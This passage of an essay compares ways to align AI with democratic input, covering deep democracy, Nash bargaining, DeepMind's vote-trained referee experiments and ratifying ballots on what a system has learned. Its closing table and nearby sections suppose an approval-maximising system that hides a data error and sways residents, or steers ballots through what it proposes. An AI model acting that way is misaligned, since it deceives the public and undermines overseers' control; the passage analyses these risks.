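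### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025), John proposed that a very powerful AI should follow a process sensitive to everything that every person values. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) By "democracy" he means this process, not present-day elections. Unlike a majority vote, it would also respond to how strongly people care, and it would give even very unusual values some influence on the future.

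John presents deep democracy as the next best thing to an AI that shares one's own values. People who tried to build such an AI for themselves might start a destructive race that most would lose. He also sees deep democracy as a hedge against moral error. If a few possible futures are vastly more valuable than the others, a world that gives some weight to every outlook has a good chance of including at least part of what matters most.

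The case for learning from a vote instead of following it literally is strongest when people care about different issues. Suppose ten residents care intensely about how the medicine rule treats disabled people and hardly at all about ventilators, while the other 90 have the opposite priorities. In separate majority votes, the ten could lose on both issues. If the system considers the issues together, it can give each group what it wants on the issue it cares about more.

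The proposal has much less detail on how to combine values when such a trade isn't available. John mentions bargaining theory as one way to approach the ideal. In Nash bargaining, the best-known version, each side scores each option by how much it would gain compared with having no agreement, and the system chooses the option with the highest product of gains. The choice therefore depends on what would happen without an agreement.

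Suppose two groups of residents are considering compromises X and Y, and the one with the larger product of gains wins. Compared with the current allocation, X gives the first group a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 10, for a product of 20. Y gives them 4 and 6, for a product of 24, so Y wins. Now suppose that if they fail to agree, the medicine is sent back, which would leave the first group 10 points worse off than the current allocation and the second group 2 points worse off. Measured from there, the gains are 12 and 12 from X, and 14 and 8 from Y. The products are 144 and 112, so X wins, although neither compromise has changed. Somebody has to choose the starting point from which gains are measured, and people who are happy with it can refuse almost any change.

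Deep democracy also demands more learning from people. To respond to everything that everyone values, a system must learn far more than a ballot can tell it, mostly by inference. A resident could not easily check whether the system had understood her values or weighed them fairly. The proposal works best if one AI, or a few, will have great influence over the future. It is less useful to a company whose models mostly carry out specific tasks for millions of users.

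### A system trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a policy that people would vote for. Four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A "referee" then divided the fund according to some rule.

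It is hard to find a rule that everyone will like. Suppose the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, and the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. If the referee divides it equally, each player gets 6.4, and the richest would have done better to keep her 10 coins. If the referee pays people in proportion to what they put in, she gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. A third rule, which pays people according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed, also gives each player 6.4 here, so the richest again has little reason to take part.

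Koster and colleagues recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate them, including how they voted. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the system's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The chance of playing under each rule again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

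| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings | 57.2% |
| People acting as referees | 62.4% |

The winning rule mostly paid players based on the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4% of the vote, no better than its strongest rival. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

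This system maximised approval without deceiving anyone. It could influence players only through the payments, and they voted after playing ten rounds under each rule. A system that also wrote the instructions or reported the earnings might have found easier ways to win votes.

The richest player in the experiment also had some protection against the majority. The rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. It failed because the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. A patient in the city who would lose under a popular rule has no similar contribution to withhold. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities if used more widely, and suggest adding protections to the training objective. They present the method as a way to design policies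 for people to consider, and don't recommend letting AI systems govern. The players didn't know whether a referee was human, so the votes don't show that people would trust an AI as referee.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a later version that is closer to a full approval loop in *Deep mechanism design*. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains simulated voters on those votes, improves the rule and repeats with new people. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who knew their behaviour would train the system might try to sway the final rule. They add that learning from votes leaves out much of what makes a democracy work, including discussion and representative leadership.

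### Requiring a vote on what the system has learned

A city can combine the two approaches by letting the system learn a theory but not act on it until residents approve. The system might study a year of ratings, propose rule B with a minimum benefit, and publish the exact wording. If residents vote yes, the new rule applies until the next ballot; otherwise the old one stays.

This keeps much of the benefit of learning, because the system can find patterns that no ballot drafter would have thought of. It also avoids the kidney problem, since the system can propose a single set of rules that fit together. But residents then have to accept or reject the whole package, which the Venice Commission discourages unless the parts are connected or the vote is on a complete revision. If the city splits the package into separate questions, the results may contradict each other again.

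The system also regains much power by choosing what to propose. Suppose the current rule gives no weight to severity, 51 residents would like a weight of 40% or more, and each resident prefers whichever weight is closer to her ideal. A system that favoured the severely ill could propose 79%, and it would pass. Even someone whose ideal is 40% would vote yes, because 79 is 39 points away and zero is 40 points away. If residents could put their own proposals on the ballot, a weight of 40% would probably beat 79%.

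Residents would approve a written rule, but the system might run on a learned scoring function that only roughly matches it. The city could attach to the ballot a list of the system's decisions in a few hundred sample cases. If the system later decided a matching case differently, anyone could show that it had departed from what residents approved.

The city could instead follow the vote literally but let the system question it. If the system found an error in the survival figures, it could ask for a second vote. Such requests need a strict limit. If each vote were equally likely to go either way, a system that could ask for two further votes whenever the result differed from the one it favored would get its favored result seven times out of eight. An independent official could decide whether an error justified another ballot.

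Residents don't have to vote on everything. Prasad suggests that an AI's most basic rules need stronger public endorsement than the rules it uses for everyday goals. The city might hold a ballot on how to weigh years against severity and let the system decide what to do with a dose that is about to spoil. The city could publish those smaller decisions and let residents overturn them later.

Such a vote would give the public more control than most exercises so far. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls for democratic governance of AI as well as democratic alignment. It describes Collective Constitutional AI, which left Anthropic in control of its products' principles, as one of the first steps. A ratifying vote would shift control to the public only if the company could not release a system whose theory the public had rejected, and if someone other than the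 company could put questions on the ballot.

### Four systems after the same vote

Suppose residents chose rule A over rule B by 51 to 49, and the city then discovers that it gave them wrong survival figures. Before this, a system that learns from votes and one that maximises approval might have behaved almost identically, since both adjust the allocation when ratings change. The error gives them different reasons to act. The table compares these two systems with one that follows the vote literally and with an approval-directed agent overseen by a doctor.

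| | Literal vote-following | Learning from votes | Maximising approval | Approval-directed agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it does after the vote | Allocates by rule A | Becomes somewhat more confident in rule A | Chooses the allocation and publicity that will get the best ratings | Chooses the allocation the doctor would rate highest after considering the vote |
| When it learns of the wrong figures | Follows rule A until another ballot | Gives the votes less weight | Hides the error if the truth would lower ratings | Reports the error if the doctor would want it to |
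| When ventilators run short | Waits for instructions | Applies what it has learned about years and severity | Does whatever will be popular | Does what it expects the doctor to approve |
| Reason to sway residents | None, if it gains nothing from who wins | None, if its own actions cannot shift what it expects to conclude | Strong | Weak, if the doctor judges whole plans in advance |
| How people can check it | Compare the doses with the ballot | Examine its assumptions about voters | Investigate how it earned its ratings | Have the doctor review a sample of decisions |
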